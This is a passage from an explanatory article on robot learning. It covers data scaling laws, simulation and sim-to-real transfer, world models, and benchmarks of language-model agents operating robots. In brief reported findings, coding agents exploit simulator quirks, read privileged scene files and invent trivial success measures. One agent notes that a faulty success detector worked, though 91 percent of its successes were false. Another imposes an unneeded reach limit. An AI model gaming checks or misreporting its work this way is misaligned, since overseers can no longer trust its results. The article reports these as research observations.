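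The largest first-person collections are about 280 times the size of the largest open teleoperation dataset. Developers therefore tend to use human recordings for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns general patterns, and then add a little robot data. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 without any robot data, then trained it on about one hour of robot data for each task. The company reports an average success rate of 99 percent on its chosen tasks, compared with 64 percent for GEN-0 and 19 percent without pretraining. It also says GEN-1 did not reach 99 percent on other tasks the company tried.

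### How much more data helps

Researchers summarise the returns to data in scaling laws. The usual form is a power law:

L(D) = (A / D)^α

Here L is the error, D the amount of data, A a constant, and α an exponent that sets how fast the error falls. Halving the error takes 2^(1/α) times as much data. *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) draws on 327 papers and reports a data exponent of 0.362 for physical robots. Since 2^(1/0.362) is about 6.8, a developer needs nearly seven times the data to halve the error. Cutting the failure rate from one attempt in ten to one in a hundred takes about 580 times the data.

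The same calculation with the exponent for language models, 0.076, gives a factor of about 9,100. Sartor and Thompson conclude that robots improve faster with scale, but the language figure is based on error in predicting the next token, while the robot figure is based on success at tasks. The robot evidence is also patchy, since only 13 percent of the papers included a scaling study, and some fitted curves may rest on as few as three points.

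The exponent depends heavily on how precise the task is. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated arms to put a peg into a hole. With 10 millimetres of clearance, the exponent was 0.72, so 2.6 times the data halved the failures. With 4 millimetres, it was 0.19, and halving the failures took 38 times the data. They estimated that no amount of data would get this system past a precision limit of about 2.35 millimetres, but adding a wrist camera or using better demonstrations lowered that limit. These results come from simulation, with one training run per data point, but they suggest that better sensors can help more than a lot of extra recording.

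First-person video seems to follow a different curve. Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of it and fitted

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

where L is the error in predicting human hand and wrist movements. The paper gives D in hours, but the formula only yields sensible values if D is in thousands of hours. Each doubling of the data then takes about 0.002 off the error. The benefit carried over to a physical robot, whose average score on five tasks rose from 0.30 to 0.71, with partial credit for unfinished work. *Motus2* (2026) found the same kind of trend with video from paired cameras. It has to level off eventually, because a straight continuation would bring the error to zero at about 3 million hours.

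The robot in the main EgoScale tests had a human-like hand with 22 degrees of freedom (independent joint movements). *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) raises the question of how much of the gain depends on that resemblance. Pretraining also helped a robot with a simpler three-fingered hand, though this was tested on only two tasks. The method still needed 20 to 100 teleoperated robot demonstrations for each main task. The best version also used 4 hours of general robot practice matched with 50 hours of similar human recordings.

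Other results are less encouraging. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), simulated robots succeeded 71.2 percent of the time after pretraining on 100 hours of video and 80.0 percent after 10,000, an average gain of 4.4 points for each tenfold increase. In a second comparison, which ran to 50,000 hours, success rose only from 87.4 to 89.0 percent in familiar scenes but rose more in unfamiliar ones. *HuGe* (2026) trained three models for humanoid robots on increasing amounts of first-person data. Two improved, but the third got worse at the largest scale, apparently because its design cut off some information about the robot's state.

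### Variety against volume

Lin and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether variety matters more than volume. They recorded over 40,000 handheld demonstrations, mostly of pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, and then tested the resulting policies more than 15,000 times on physical robots. Performance depended on how many different places and objects the training data covered. The shortfall from a perfect score fell as a power law in the number of place-and-object pairs, with exponents of 0.58 for pouring and 0.68 for the mouse, so tripling the number of pairs roughly halved the shortfall. Extra demonstrations of the same object in the same place stopped helping after about 50.

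The researchers then sent four people out for one afternoon to record two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging chargers, in 32 settings. Policies trained on these recordings succeeded about 90 percent of the time in places that were not in the training data. This is strong evidence for recording in varied settings, though each policy could do only one fairly simple task. The study did not test how much variety a robot needs before it can do a task it was not trained on.

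Generalist also says that quality and diversity matter more than volume. Its published comparison is weaker evidence, because it varies both the supplier and the type of data, and the prediction errors differ by less than 5 percent. *Mind to Hand* (2025) fits its results with a formula in which data lose value each time a model trains on them again. Peng Pai of the robotics company Coowa told Huxiu's panel that a robot may learn almost nothing from 100 kilometres of empty road, but a good deal from one plastic bag at a busy market crossing.

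### Data from robots at work

If a company hired 1,000 operators and each recorded 2,000 hours a year, together they would produce 2 million hours, or 228 years, of data annually. This would cost 1 to 2 billion yuan a year at the Chinese price for teleoperation, and the operators would need 438 years to close Goldberg's gap.

About 230 robots working around the clock would log as many hours as the 1,000 operators, and customers would pay for the robots' work. Goldberg's parcel-sorting company, Ambi Robotics, collected 22 robot-years of data in four years while sorting over 100 million packages. That is about 48,000 hours a year, or a fortieth of what the operators would log. A fleet of 100,000 robots could log 100,000 years of data in a year, but a company can deploy that many only after they become useful.

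The number of hours a fleet runs is a poor measure of how useful its data is, however. The world's 4.7 million industrial robots would pass Goldberg's total in eight days if they ran nonstop and somebody saved the logs. Most repeat the same weld or spray pattern, so their logs would be of little use for training a household robot. Fleet logs do contain real sensor readings, motor movements and failures, which human video lacks. But a log of a dropped package doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, unless a person steps in and demonstrates it.

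### Robots that practise on their own

Robots can also collect data without an operator, by practising in a loop:

1. Software proposes a task that the robot has some chance of completing.
2. The robot attempts it and records its sensor readings and movements.
3. A detector decides whether the attempt succeeded.
4. A person or a machine puts the objects back.
5. Software filters out faulty or uninformative recordings.
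6. Developers retrain the policy and start again.

Picking objects out of a bin suits this loop. The gripper can sense whether it is holding something, and dropping the object back into the bin resets the scene. Most housework is harder. A robot that has learned to fold a shirt must also learn to crumple it, and one that pours water needs somebody to dry the table. A detector that accepts sloppy folds will train the policy to make more of them. The loop is also slow at the start. If a robot succeeds once in 100 attempts and each attempt takes a minute, it records only about 14 successes a day.

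According to Inference Magazine, Google built an "arm farm" whose robots attempted tasks around the clock, but later closed it. The idea may still be sound, since companies drop research for many reasons and the control policies available to those robots were much weaker than today's.

Keeping the machines running is another problem. SoTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, by the founders of a startup that is building a robot fleet for hire, explains that a setup with hundreds of parts works only when all of them work. If a robot has 200 parts and each works 99.9 percent of the time, the whole robot works only 82 percent of the time. The founders say that testing a new version of a policy on physical robots takes days or weeks, because someone has to run the trials and reset the scene after every attempt. They have an interest in stressing the difficulty, but they also deal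 with it every day.

A policy can improve with practice through reinforcement learning. Generalist attributes GEN-1's speed partly to learning from experience. The robot folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for earlier systems, and can work faster than the people who demonstrated the task. The company does not separate the effect of practice from that of its other improvements. *From Pretraining to Proficiency* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to individual steps of longer tasks, such as putting earbuds into their case, with little human intervention. The earbud policy started from 8.5 hours of demonstrations. The researchers recorded 32 minutes of these themselves and took the rest from ABC-130K.

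It is less clear whether robots in paid service improve in the same way. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that most published scaling laws cover data gathered before deployment, and that none directly describes a robot that keeps turning new experience into lasting skills. Without such a law, nobody can say how many hours of fleet logs would train a robot as well as one hour of good demonstrations.

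### What AI could speed up

AI could make the biggest immediate difference in preparing recordings. If an hour of video costs 100 yuan to capture and 600 to prepare, software that did all the preparation for free would cut the total from 700 yuan to 100. Researchers at Ant Group already use software to filter and label video recorded with a smartphone on a neck mount, 易 reports. *Open-AoE* offers about 2,000 hours of video that more than 500 people filmed on their phones, along with hand positions, camera paths and timed descriptions of each action.

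AI could also choose what to record. Lin and colleagues collected 120 demonstrations in each setting before finding that about 50 were enough. A planner that detected this during collection could have sent the demonstrators to a new setting and saved more than half of their time.

Better learning methods could help even more. A method that learns ten times as much from each hour of data has the same effect as collecting ten times the data, which reduces the error by 57 percent under Sartor and Thompson's exponent. Generalist says that GEN-1 matched GEN-0 in some tests while using a tenth of the task-specific data.

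How fast AI could find such methods depends on whether it can recognise a good one without testing it on a robot. Allshire and colleagues found that a policy's error in predicting recorded actions correlated with its performance on physical robots, and Zheng and colleagues found much the same for human movements. But Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often failed to track real performance, and Xu and colleagues found a similar problem in simulation. Even Allshire's group uses such measures only for small design decisions and tests the major ones on robots. An AI that relied on prediction error alone could therefore evaluate thousands of ideas quickly but choose the wrong one.

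Recording happens in real time, but many people can record at once. JD plans to involve up to 600,000 people, who could together record 10 million hours in about 17 hours each. Practice is harder to speed up, because each policy learns from the mistakes of the previous one, so the rounds have to happen in sequence. More robots shorten each round, but somebody still has to retrain the policy, install it and repair whatever broke. If a round takes a week, a laboratory can complete only 52 a year, no matter how fast its AI works between rounds.

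## Simulation as a substitute for physical trials

A simulator can run faster than real time, and one computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. If it runs 4,096 copies at ten times real time, it produces 40,960 hours, or about 4.7 years, of experience every hour. A hundred such computers would generate Goldberg's 100,000 years in nine days. With that much data, the remaining difficulty is the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy or design that works in simulation is tried on a physical robot.

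### How a simulator moves a robot

The simulator stores the positions q and velocities v of every joint and object. It finds their accelerations a from an equation of motion:

M(q)a = τ + Jᵀf − c(q, v)

Here M(q) describes how the mass is distributed, τ is the motors' torques, f is the contact forces, and c covers gravity and effects such as centrifugal force. The matrix Jᵀ converts a force at a point of contact into its effect on the joints. To move time forward by a short step h, perhaps 5 milliseconds, the program does the following:

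1. It runs the policy and the low-level controller to get the motor torques.
2. It finds where bodies touch or overlap.
3. It calculates contact forces that keep the bodies from sinking into each other, with friction limited to μ times the force pressing the surfaces together.
4. It solves the equation for a, adds ha to the velocities, and then adds hv to the positions.
5. It calculates what the robot's sensors would now measure.

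Simulating 4,096 copies at ten times real time, in steps of 5 milliseconds, takes about 8 million steps a second. Graphics processors can manage this because they apply the same arithmetic to many sets of numbers at once. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin and colleagues used this parallelism to train a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes and on rough ground in about twenty. The policy then worked on the physical machine.

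Simulating camera images and many-jointed hands takes much more computation. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that Nvidia's latest training software ran up to 2.5 times as fast as an earlier version on a test in which a simulated hand works from camera images.

### Randomising and calibrating the physics

No simulator has exactly the right friction, masses and motor delays. Domain randomisation therefore gives each simulated copy different values, so that the policy has to work in all of them. The policy is trained to maximise its average total reward over a chosen range of these values. It should then also work on the physical robot, whose values are just one more variation.

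In 2018, OpenAI measured the effect of randomisation with a robot hand that turned a block to requested positions. The policy trained with randomisation made a median of 13 turns in a row on the physical hand, while the one trained without it made none. But a policy trained on a wide range of surfaces, from ice to rubber, may walk slowly on all of them or fail to learn at all.

The alternative is to fit the simulator to measurements, which engineers call system identification. They put the physical robot through known movements, repeat the movements in simulation, and adjust the simulator's parameters, ξ, until the two match as closely as possible. But different values can fit equally well, so a simulator that matches every measurement so far can still be wrong about the next task. For example, pushing a box slowly across a table takes a force of μmg, where μ is the coefficient of friction,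 m is the mass of the box and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 2-kilogram box with μ at 0.3 and a 3-kilogram box with μ at 0.2 both need about 5.9 newtons, so slow pushing can't distinguish them. Lifting can, because the heavier box needs 50% more force.

### Why walking transferred before handling objects

According to Ambi Robotics, simulation is very good at teaching robots to control their own parts but less good at teaching them to interact with other things. The makers of a walking robot know the weight and shape of its legs from the design files. Its feet touch the ground at a few points, the ground is usually rigid, and the joint sensors detect a stumble quickly enough for the robot to correct it with its next step.

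Walking also tolerates errors in friction. A foot that pushes sideways with 30 percent of the weight it carries won't slip whether the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.6 or 0.8. Suppose instead that two fingers hold a cup weighing 5 newtons, and the policy has learned in simulation to squeeze with exactly 5 newtons per finger, which is enough when μ is 0.5. If the real value is 0.4, the grip supports only 4 newtons and the cup falls. Squeezing harder would solve the problem for a steel cup, but it could crush a paper one.

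Soft objects and objects that must fit together precisely are even harder to simulate. *RoboSimStudio* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated USB-C plug that fits its socket with less than a millimetre to spare, so a small error in either shape can affect whether it goes in. It also shows that folding a simulated towel with the same dragging motion at four stiffness settings produces four different shapes. To simulate touch, the program must also model how the skin of the robot's fingertip deforms. The robot-fleet founders writing in SoTA Letters say that simulators still tend to get contact and soft materials wrong.

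Simulation tools are improving. Docca says Nvidia's simulator can now model cables, cloth and a strawberry that deforms in a robot's grip, and that one company is using it to train an arm to swap Ethernet cables. These examples come from a vendor, and a simulator that can model cables may still get a particular cable's stiffness wrong.

### How often simulated success carries over

Researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also works on the robot, according to the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026). The survey also finds that simulation can rank policies much as physical tests do. That helps in choosing between policies, but even when the rankings match, success rates can be much lower on the robot. If three policies succeed 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time in simulation and 50, 40 and 30 percent on the robot, the correlation is perfect, but the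 best policy still fails half the time on the robot.

One of the few direct measurements in the survey comes from Agentic RSR, a system in which an AI writes robot programs and tests them in a simulated reconstruction of the real scene. Its programs solved 10 tasks in simulation, and 8 of those on the real robot. With so few tasks, the true rate of transfer from simulation to the robot could be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

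*RoboBuilder* (2026) found a much larger gap when AI agents designed small robots to cross obstacles. With the published data for standard parts, 15 initial designs passed in simulation, but none crossed the physical course.

The difference between 8 out of 10 and 0 out of 15 partly reflects different tasks, but the search for a passing design can also widen the gap. A program that tries a thousand designs and keeps the one with the best score will tend to pick one whose simulated score is too high. A better optimiser can make this worse because it is better at finding the simulator's errors. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs, treat the simulator as a complete description of the task and may exploit quirks of its contact physics. They may also use information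 that a real robot lacks. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with access to the simulator's internal state scored 85 to 96 percent on benchmarks.

### From AI-written rewards to AI-written simulators

AI first contributed by writing reward functions for reinforcement learning. In *Eureka* (2024), Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 the simulator's code and a task description. GPT-4 wrote several reward functions, the system trained a policy with each, and GPT-4 used the results to write better ones. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 percent of 29 simulated tasks, with an average improvement of 52 percent.

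That did not address the sim-to-real gap, so the group's next system, *DrEureka* (2024), also chose the ranges for domain randomisation, though people still had to supply the simulator. It tested a policy under many physical values to find where it still worked, and the language model then used the results to pick the ranges. A physical four-legged robot trained this way walked 34 percent faster than one trained with human-designed settings, and it learned to balance on a yoga ball.

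Coding agents can now build much of that too. *Video2World* (2026) sets this as a test, in which an agent has to turn a video of a robot at work into a running simulation and a program for the simulated robot. At Berkeley, Chen and colleagues went one step further and took the result back to a physical robot. In their task, one robot arm holds a bar while the other wipes off a stripe of marker with a sponge. The work went as follows:

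1. Two coding agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each received a smartphone video of the task, without design files or calibrated cameras.
2. Working through an interface that reported contacts, slips and object positions, each built a simulation in about an hour. One had a verified simulated wipe after 56 minutes.
3. The researchers used the toolkit to vary the sponge's stiffness and generate 30 layouts of the bar and sponge.
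4. AI agents revised the robot's program 14 times, and the area wiped in simulation rose from 0 to 100 percent.
5. The physical robot ran the program and completed the task.
6. In one physical run, the wiping motion pushed a support of the bar out of place, and the sponge lost contact.
7. An agent received the video of the failure and a description of it. It found that the simulation had fixed the supports in place, and it let them move. The new simulation reproduced the shifting and tipping.

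To write the program, the researchers used *GaP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which assembles a graph of ready-made modules for seeing, grasping and moving. *GaP* keeps the agents that write the program separate from the testing, because coding agents sometimes invent trivial measures of success. The original method requires 3D models of the objects as input, but building the simulation from a video removes much of the work of preparing them.

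An hour is impressive for work that used to need a specialist, although the agents relied on the toolkit's existing material models and robot descriptions. The researchers call their work a pilot study. They studied one task, judged the match between simulation and reality mostly by eye, and did not report a second physical run with the corrected simulation.

Lorica (2026), in *I changed my mind about world models*, attributes the failure to the bar's mass, which the model could not reliably infer from the video. The paper instead attributes it to the fixed supports. If the problem had been uncertainty about the mass, the simulator could have randomised the mass across runs. But the supports stayed fixed in all 30 layouts and at every stiffness, so more runs of the same simulation would never have revealed this error.

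### A test in working warehouses

Lorica relays a report from Ambi Robotics that its AI agents analysed 500 events from parcel-sorting robots in production and developed three candidate fixes in about ten hours. The company then tried all three on robots in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two slowed the robots down. The third added 4.2 packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30 percent of its US fleet.

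The gain of 4.2 packages an hour is roughly 0.8 percent, since Goldberg's earlier figures of 100 million packages in 22 robot-years work out at about 520 an hour. Small gains can be worth having in a warehouse, but they take a lot of testing to detect. If the hourly count typically varies by 50 packages, a difference of 4.2 stands out clearly from chance only after more than 1,100 robot-hours with the change and as many without it.

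The timing matters more for the forecasts. The AI's work took about ten hours and the trial took 240, so an infinitely fast AI would have shortened the cycle by only 4 percent. The AI could have helped much more by predicting which two fixes would fail, or by using the ten-day trial to test thirty good ideas on different robots.

### Learned world models

A world model replaces the hand-written equations with a neural network that predicts what happens next in a scene, often as video. Given the current state s and the robot's action a, it estimates the probability of each possible next state, p(s′ | s, a). The network learns from recordings how towels move, so nobody has to specify a towel's stiffness.

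Robots can practise inside such a model. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu and colleagues had a four-legged robot alternate between physical movement and practice in a world model that it was learning at the same time. It learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour of physical practice. In *Ctrl-World* (2025), Guo and colleagues let a policy attempt object-handling tasks inside a world model, then trained the policy on the successful attempts. Its average success rate on unfamiliar instructions and objects rose from 38.7 to 83.4 percent.

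A world model can also be used to test robot policies. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of a policy on five tasks. The model could predict which versions would do better. As with conventional simulators, this is easier than predicting how often each version will fail.

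Nvidia's GR00T 2 combines the policy and the world model in one network. Docca reports that it completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of those tasks, and averaged 71 percent with one demonstration per task and 95 percent with five. Completing a task at least once is a weak test, because a policy that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65 percent chance of doing so in ten attempts.

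World models can make objects vanish, merge or change shape. A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may show a cup rising with the gripper even though the fingers missed it, which makes a bad policy look good. Errors also accumulate, because each prediction becomes the input to the next. If a model had a 2 percent chance of a serious mistake in every simulated second, only 30 percent of its one-minute videos would be free of serious mistakes. For four-minute videos, the length of Figure's dishwasher run, the share would be less than 1 percent. Like recorded video, predicted video also leaves out contact forces.

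Lorica now doubts that learned world models are always necessary. For well-defined industrial jobs, a general AI model can write the simulation and an ordinary physics engine can compute the motion, as in the sponge task. World models seem more useful where the equations are hard to write, but their predictions are also hardest to check in those cases.

### Whether better AI could make physical trials unnecessary

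The optimistic argument is that the laws of motion are known, so a sufficiently capable AI could calculate what a robot will do. It could write better simulators, run them faster and notice omissions that a human engineer would miss. Many people would guess that an unsecured support might slide, so a better AI might have made it movable in the simulation from the start. The AI could also build a dozen simulations with different assumptions and reject any policy that failed in one of them.

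A simulator needs measurements of particular objects as well as the laws of physics. The friction between a worn gripper and a damp box, for example, depends on that gripper and that box, and somebody has to measure it. Nobody can measure every property of every object, so engineers have to decide which effects matter. If they leave out an important one, the simulator can predict the wrong outcome even when everything it includes is accurate. Engineers often learn which effects matter from a failure, as the Berkeley group did.

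There is encouraging evidence that AI can make each physical trial more informative. In *RoboBuilder*, agents watched a video of their robot's failure, then redesigned the robot and sometimes corrected the simulator. This removed 72 percent of the failures at the first two of three difficulty levels. In *SimEX* (2026), a coding agent returns to simulation between physical trials to diagnose failures and screen repairs. This worked better than transferring directly from simulation or improving the program through physical trials alone, although the experiments used only one type of robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes a similar system that used about ten minutes of physical practice to learn tasks such as folding a towel.

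For tasks like these, ten minutes of physical practice would cause hardly any delay. Old recordings can also replace some new trials, because an AI can check a simulator against thousands of logged grasps without moving a robot. They should replace the most trials for familiar objects and conditions, where earlier measurements still apply, and the fewest for a new material, sensor or hand.

Proving that a robot is reliable takes longer than teaching it. To show with 95 percent confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. They could run most of these in simulation only if they knew from physical data that the simulator reproduced the rare failures. At a minute each, 3,000 physical attempts take one robot 50 hours. A hundred robots could finish in half an hour, if that many are available and testers can reset the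 scene after every attempt.

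## General-purpose AI models operating robots

A human pilot controls a robot entirely through sensor readings and commands, and an AI could use the same link. If people really do learn to pilot an unfamiliar robot in hours, the argument in the reader comment on Inference Magazine's article implies that an AI as capable as a person could get as much out of the robot's hardware as a human pilot does. Nobody would first have to collect 100,000 years of data, close the sim-to-real gap or carry out any other programme of robotics research.

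### Whether remote work includes fast control

Binder reaches the same conclusion from his claim that remote work, such as mechanical engineering and animation, already demands real-time control.

The disputed step is real-time control. An engineer can think about a bracket for ten minutes, and an animator can spend an hour on one second of film, but someone piloting a robot may have to correct a movement within a tenth of a second. Some remote jobs, such as flying a drone, also demand quick reactions. If "every remote job" includes piloting robots, the claim is true by definition and doesn't help us judge how hard piloting is for an AI. If it doesn't, an AI could do every remote job and still be unable to control a robot in real time.

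Binder's own description of recent progress fits this distinction. He writes that language models increasingly supply high-level control, while training on recordings of teleoperation is supplying the low-level dexterity that people have by instinct. Producing those recordings and training on them is robotics research, which, according to the argument, should be unnecessary.

### Three ways for a language model to run a robot

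A language model can control a robot live by choosing each command. It receives a camera image and the joint readings, chooses a small movement, waits for the robot to carry it out, then checks a new image and new readings before choosing the next one. It can also write a control program, a method called code-as-policy. The program might find a cup in the camera image, calculate its position, move the arm there and close the gripper without calling the model again. Or the model can give short instructions such as "walk forward" to a trained policy, a network that controls the joints.

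Researchers at Anthropic compared these methods in July 2026 in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026). They estimate that balancing a legged robot by direct command requires about 83 decisions a second. The models they tested made one decision every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow.

The team therefore paused the simulator while the models were thinking, but live control still mostly failed. The best model controlling a simulated arm live completed 5.5 percent of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. The models did better when they wrote programs to control legged robots. Several wrote programs that balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, but none got a humanoid to stand up from the floor.

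Trained policies raised performance much further, but having a language model supervise them often lowered it. On object-handling tasks, a vision-language-action model did better alone than with a language model overseeing it. Older language models wiped out most of its performance, while the best recent ones reduced it only slightly and helped with tasks it could not do alone.

| | Live commands | Control program | Trained policy |
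|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One decision every few seconds | Many commands a second | Many commands a second, with occasional instructions from the language model |
| Cost | Model calls throughout every task | Model calls mainly while writing and revising the program | Training the policy first, then model calls for supervision |
| Typical failure | The robot falls, or the object moves, before the next decision | Something happens that the program does not allow for | The task lies outside the policy's training, or the language model overrules a good action |

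Speed matters less for an arm bolted to a table, which can stop and wait, so Berman and colleagues think a fixed arm controlled by a language model is already a plausible product, for example in laboratories or light manufacturing.

### The Embodied First Exam

A much larger test followed in November 2026. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied First Exam*, gave coding agents 1,156 simulated tasks on 47 robots, including arms, hands, humanoids and drones. The agents could choose any of the three methods, and could train a policy themselves. The exam has three settings:

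- In the Standard Setting, the agent gets only what a real robot's sensors would provide, such as camera images, depth and joint readings. It usually cannot reset the scene after a mistake, though nine of the 35 groups of tasks allow between 3 and 50 resets. The simulation pauses while the agent thinks.
- The Realtime Setting is the same except that the simulation keeps running. For the tasks that need the most computing, it runs at a fixed fraction of normal speed.
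- In the Privileged Setting, the agent can read the exact state of the simulation and reset it without limit. It then submits a recorded sequence of movements or, for some tasks, a program, which a separate grader runs.

The published scores cover a core set of 456 hard tasks. The researchers left out tasks that they judged easy or that a screening model, GPT-6 Luna, had solved, unless the designers of a task's group asked to keep it. The scores are therefore lower than they would be on the whole exam. The screening may also have made the core set especially hard for GPT-6 Astra, because it belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Luna and probably succeeds on similar tasks.

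| Model | Standard, 456 tests | Privileged, 391 tests | Realtime, 54 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.6% | 77.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25.0% | 59.3% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.1% | 42.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 10.1% | 37.6% | 7.4% |

GPT-6 Astra's similar Standard and Realtime scores are misleading because the two columns cover different tasks. On the 54 tasks that have both versions, it solved 23 in the Standard setting, where the simulation paused for the model, and 17 in Realtime, where it did not. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 10 to 4, and Gemini 4 Argon from 15 to 5.

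The connecting software also affects the scores. GPT-6 Astra solved 33.6 percent of the tests in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, but only 22 percent in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each agent attempted each test once, so small differences between models may be luck.

### What the agents lacked under realistic conditions

On the 391 tasks with both a Privileged and a Standard version, GPT-6 Astra solved 77.5 percent with full access to the simulator and 30 percent with realistic sensing. To find out what caused the gap, Wang and colleagues restored two of the missing advantages separately. The baseline for this experiment was 28 percent instead of 30 because tasks that depend on timing ran in real time.

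| What GPT-6 Astra received | Success on the 391 tasks |
|---|---|
| Realistic sensing only | 28% |
| Exact positions and speeds of all objects | 45% |
| Unlimited resets and saved states | 53% |
| Both | 68% |

Resets helped the agent more than information did. Two-thirds of the successes with resets came in episodes that started from a saved state, which let the agent repeat the hard part of a task without redoing the rest. A robot in a physical kitchen can't return to a saved state after a glass breaks.

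Much of the gap comes from precise work. At steps that need a tight fit, an exact position or contact with a moving object, the agents' failure rate rose from 22 percent in the Privileged Setting to 56 percent in the Standard one. At coarser steps, it rose from 22 to 38 percent. One agent trying to insert a key dropped it at least nine times and missed by about 9 millimetres on its best attempt.

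Knowing exactly where everything was helped little with these precise steps. GPT-6 Astra failed 91 tests of them in the baseline run. When it retried those tests, it solved 19 percent with no extra help, 21 percent with exact object information, and 36 percent with resets. This suggests that the agent's main difficulty on these steps was controlling contact, although the failure labels do not distinguish perception errors from movement errors.

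The exam is stricter in one respect than the teleoperation argument requires, because most Standard tests allow no second try. People who learn to use a robot in hours spend those hours practising, and somebody puts the objects back after each mistake. The 53 percent result with resets may be closer to the relevant figure, although restoring a saved state is more convenient than any real practice session.

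In a small physical demonstration that did allow practice, two agents used a robot arm to try to guide a metal loop along a bent wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65 percent of the wire in its first four trials and 94 percent in its last four, completing it twice. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 35 to 62.5 percent. Each agent did only one series of eight trials, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

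### How slow models handled fast tasks

Agents sent commands live in 61 percent of a sample of Standard attempts, but used a program in 97 percent of attempts in the Realtime Setting. GPT-6 Astra won a simulated badminton match 11–4 without having to react quickly itself. It used a program that tracked the shuttlecock through two cameras, predicted its flight and swung the racket. Whenever play stopped, the model read the program's records and revised the program.

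In the football task, each agent had to control two humanoid robots joint by joint. One version supplied a graphics processor, a reinforcement-learning library, copies of the match for training and an example of how to train a walking policy. With these, agents trained policies in 17 of 20 attempts under the Standard and Realtime settings and won four matches, all with trained policies. Without them, agents wrote walking programs by hand and won none of 20. GPT-6 Astra won 10–8 with the resources but lost 3–13 without them, after its robots fell 59 times. This was a single task, and its two versions differed in several ways, but it shows an agent doing robotics research within the four hours allowed for a match.

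Operating a robot this way is still expensive. GPT-6 Astra's Standard attempts cost an average of $27.10 each at list prices. Since it solved about a third of them, each solved test cost about $81, enough to pay a $30-an-hour worker for nearly three hours. Binder expects such costs to matter only briefly, because the price of a given level of AI capability falls quickly every year.

### Learning or just trying again

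The claim that people need only hours with a new robot is about learning, which success rates alone do not measure. If an agent has a probability p of writing a working program in one attempt, its chance of getting at least one in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 20 percent, three attempts give a 49 percent chance, even if the agent learns nothing between them.

In *SEAR*, published in October 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues at the company Luma AI describe a test designed to separate the two. They ran seven language models on 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. They compared one long session with the best of three fresh attempts that together had the same total time. They also compared agents that could save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks with agents that could not. They ran most of the simulated comparisons three times. A separate grader tested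 the finished programs on starting positions that the agents had never seen.

Whether one long session worked better than several short attempts depended on how soon a model first succeeded. On the hardest group of simulated tasks in RoboLab, Kimi K3 typically needed 88 minutes to succeed. It scored 30.1 percent with one two-hour session but only 6.4 percent with three 40-minute attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol typically succeeded within 21 minutes and did slightly better with three short attempts, so simple repetition explains its result equally well.

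Some models did much better with a library of experience from earlier tasks. A library raised Kimi K3's RoboLab score from 30.1 to 51.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9 percent without a library, 42.4 percent with its own, and 60.6 percent with one written by Claude Opus 5. Agents can also save incorrect information. In one run, Opus wrote a program to detect success and recorded in its notes that the program worked. The program later reported 699 successes, 91 percent of which were false. That run scored 4.6 percent, while two otherwise identical runs scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent.

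These simulated results support the claim that a capable model can learn an unfamiliar robot task in hours. With two hours per task and no library, Opus scored 61.9 percent on RoboLab. However, in 1,533 of 1,743 RoboLab runs, it read the simulator's scene files, which describe the exact shapes of objects and would not be available to the pilot of a real robot.

Programs that worked during practice also failed more often when conditions changed. Opus's programs succeeded 87.8 percent of the time from new starting positions in tasks they had practised, and 59.7 percent when the scene or the robot's hardware had changed. When the researchers moved the main camera in one group of tasks, success fell to 9 percent, because the programs still calculated positions from the old viewpoint and the model was no longer running to detect the error. A trained vision-language-action model still succeeded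 69 percent of the time.

### Practice and performance on a physical robot

The five physical tasks used a pair of robot arms with simple grippers. The agents had to put a banana in a bowl, push a T-shaped block into position, stand a cup upright, stack blocks and spell "SEAR" with letters. They had up to 12 hours to practise each task, and also had to learn to reset the scene. A human operator then arranged new scenes for the test.

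Success in practice did not reliably predict success in the test. Six of the practice runs in which agents wrote programs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the six programs succeeded on all ten new scenes, and two succeeded on only four each. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' own resets, which seldom created difficult starting positions. When Opus practised with the T-shaped block, 10 of its 64 starts required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of 10 in the operator's test.

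Agents also gave up on things the robot could do. Claude Fable 5.1 set a reach limit of 49 centimetres with the gripper vertical, although tilting the gripper by 15 degrees extended the robot's reach to 56 centimetres. Two test scenes required a reach beyond the limit, and the model's program failed on both. The researchers examined all 116 failures and partial successes and found no scene that was physically impossible, so the hardware was good enough for these tasks.

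Keeping the model in control during the test made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra and almost none to Fable 5.1:

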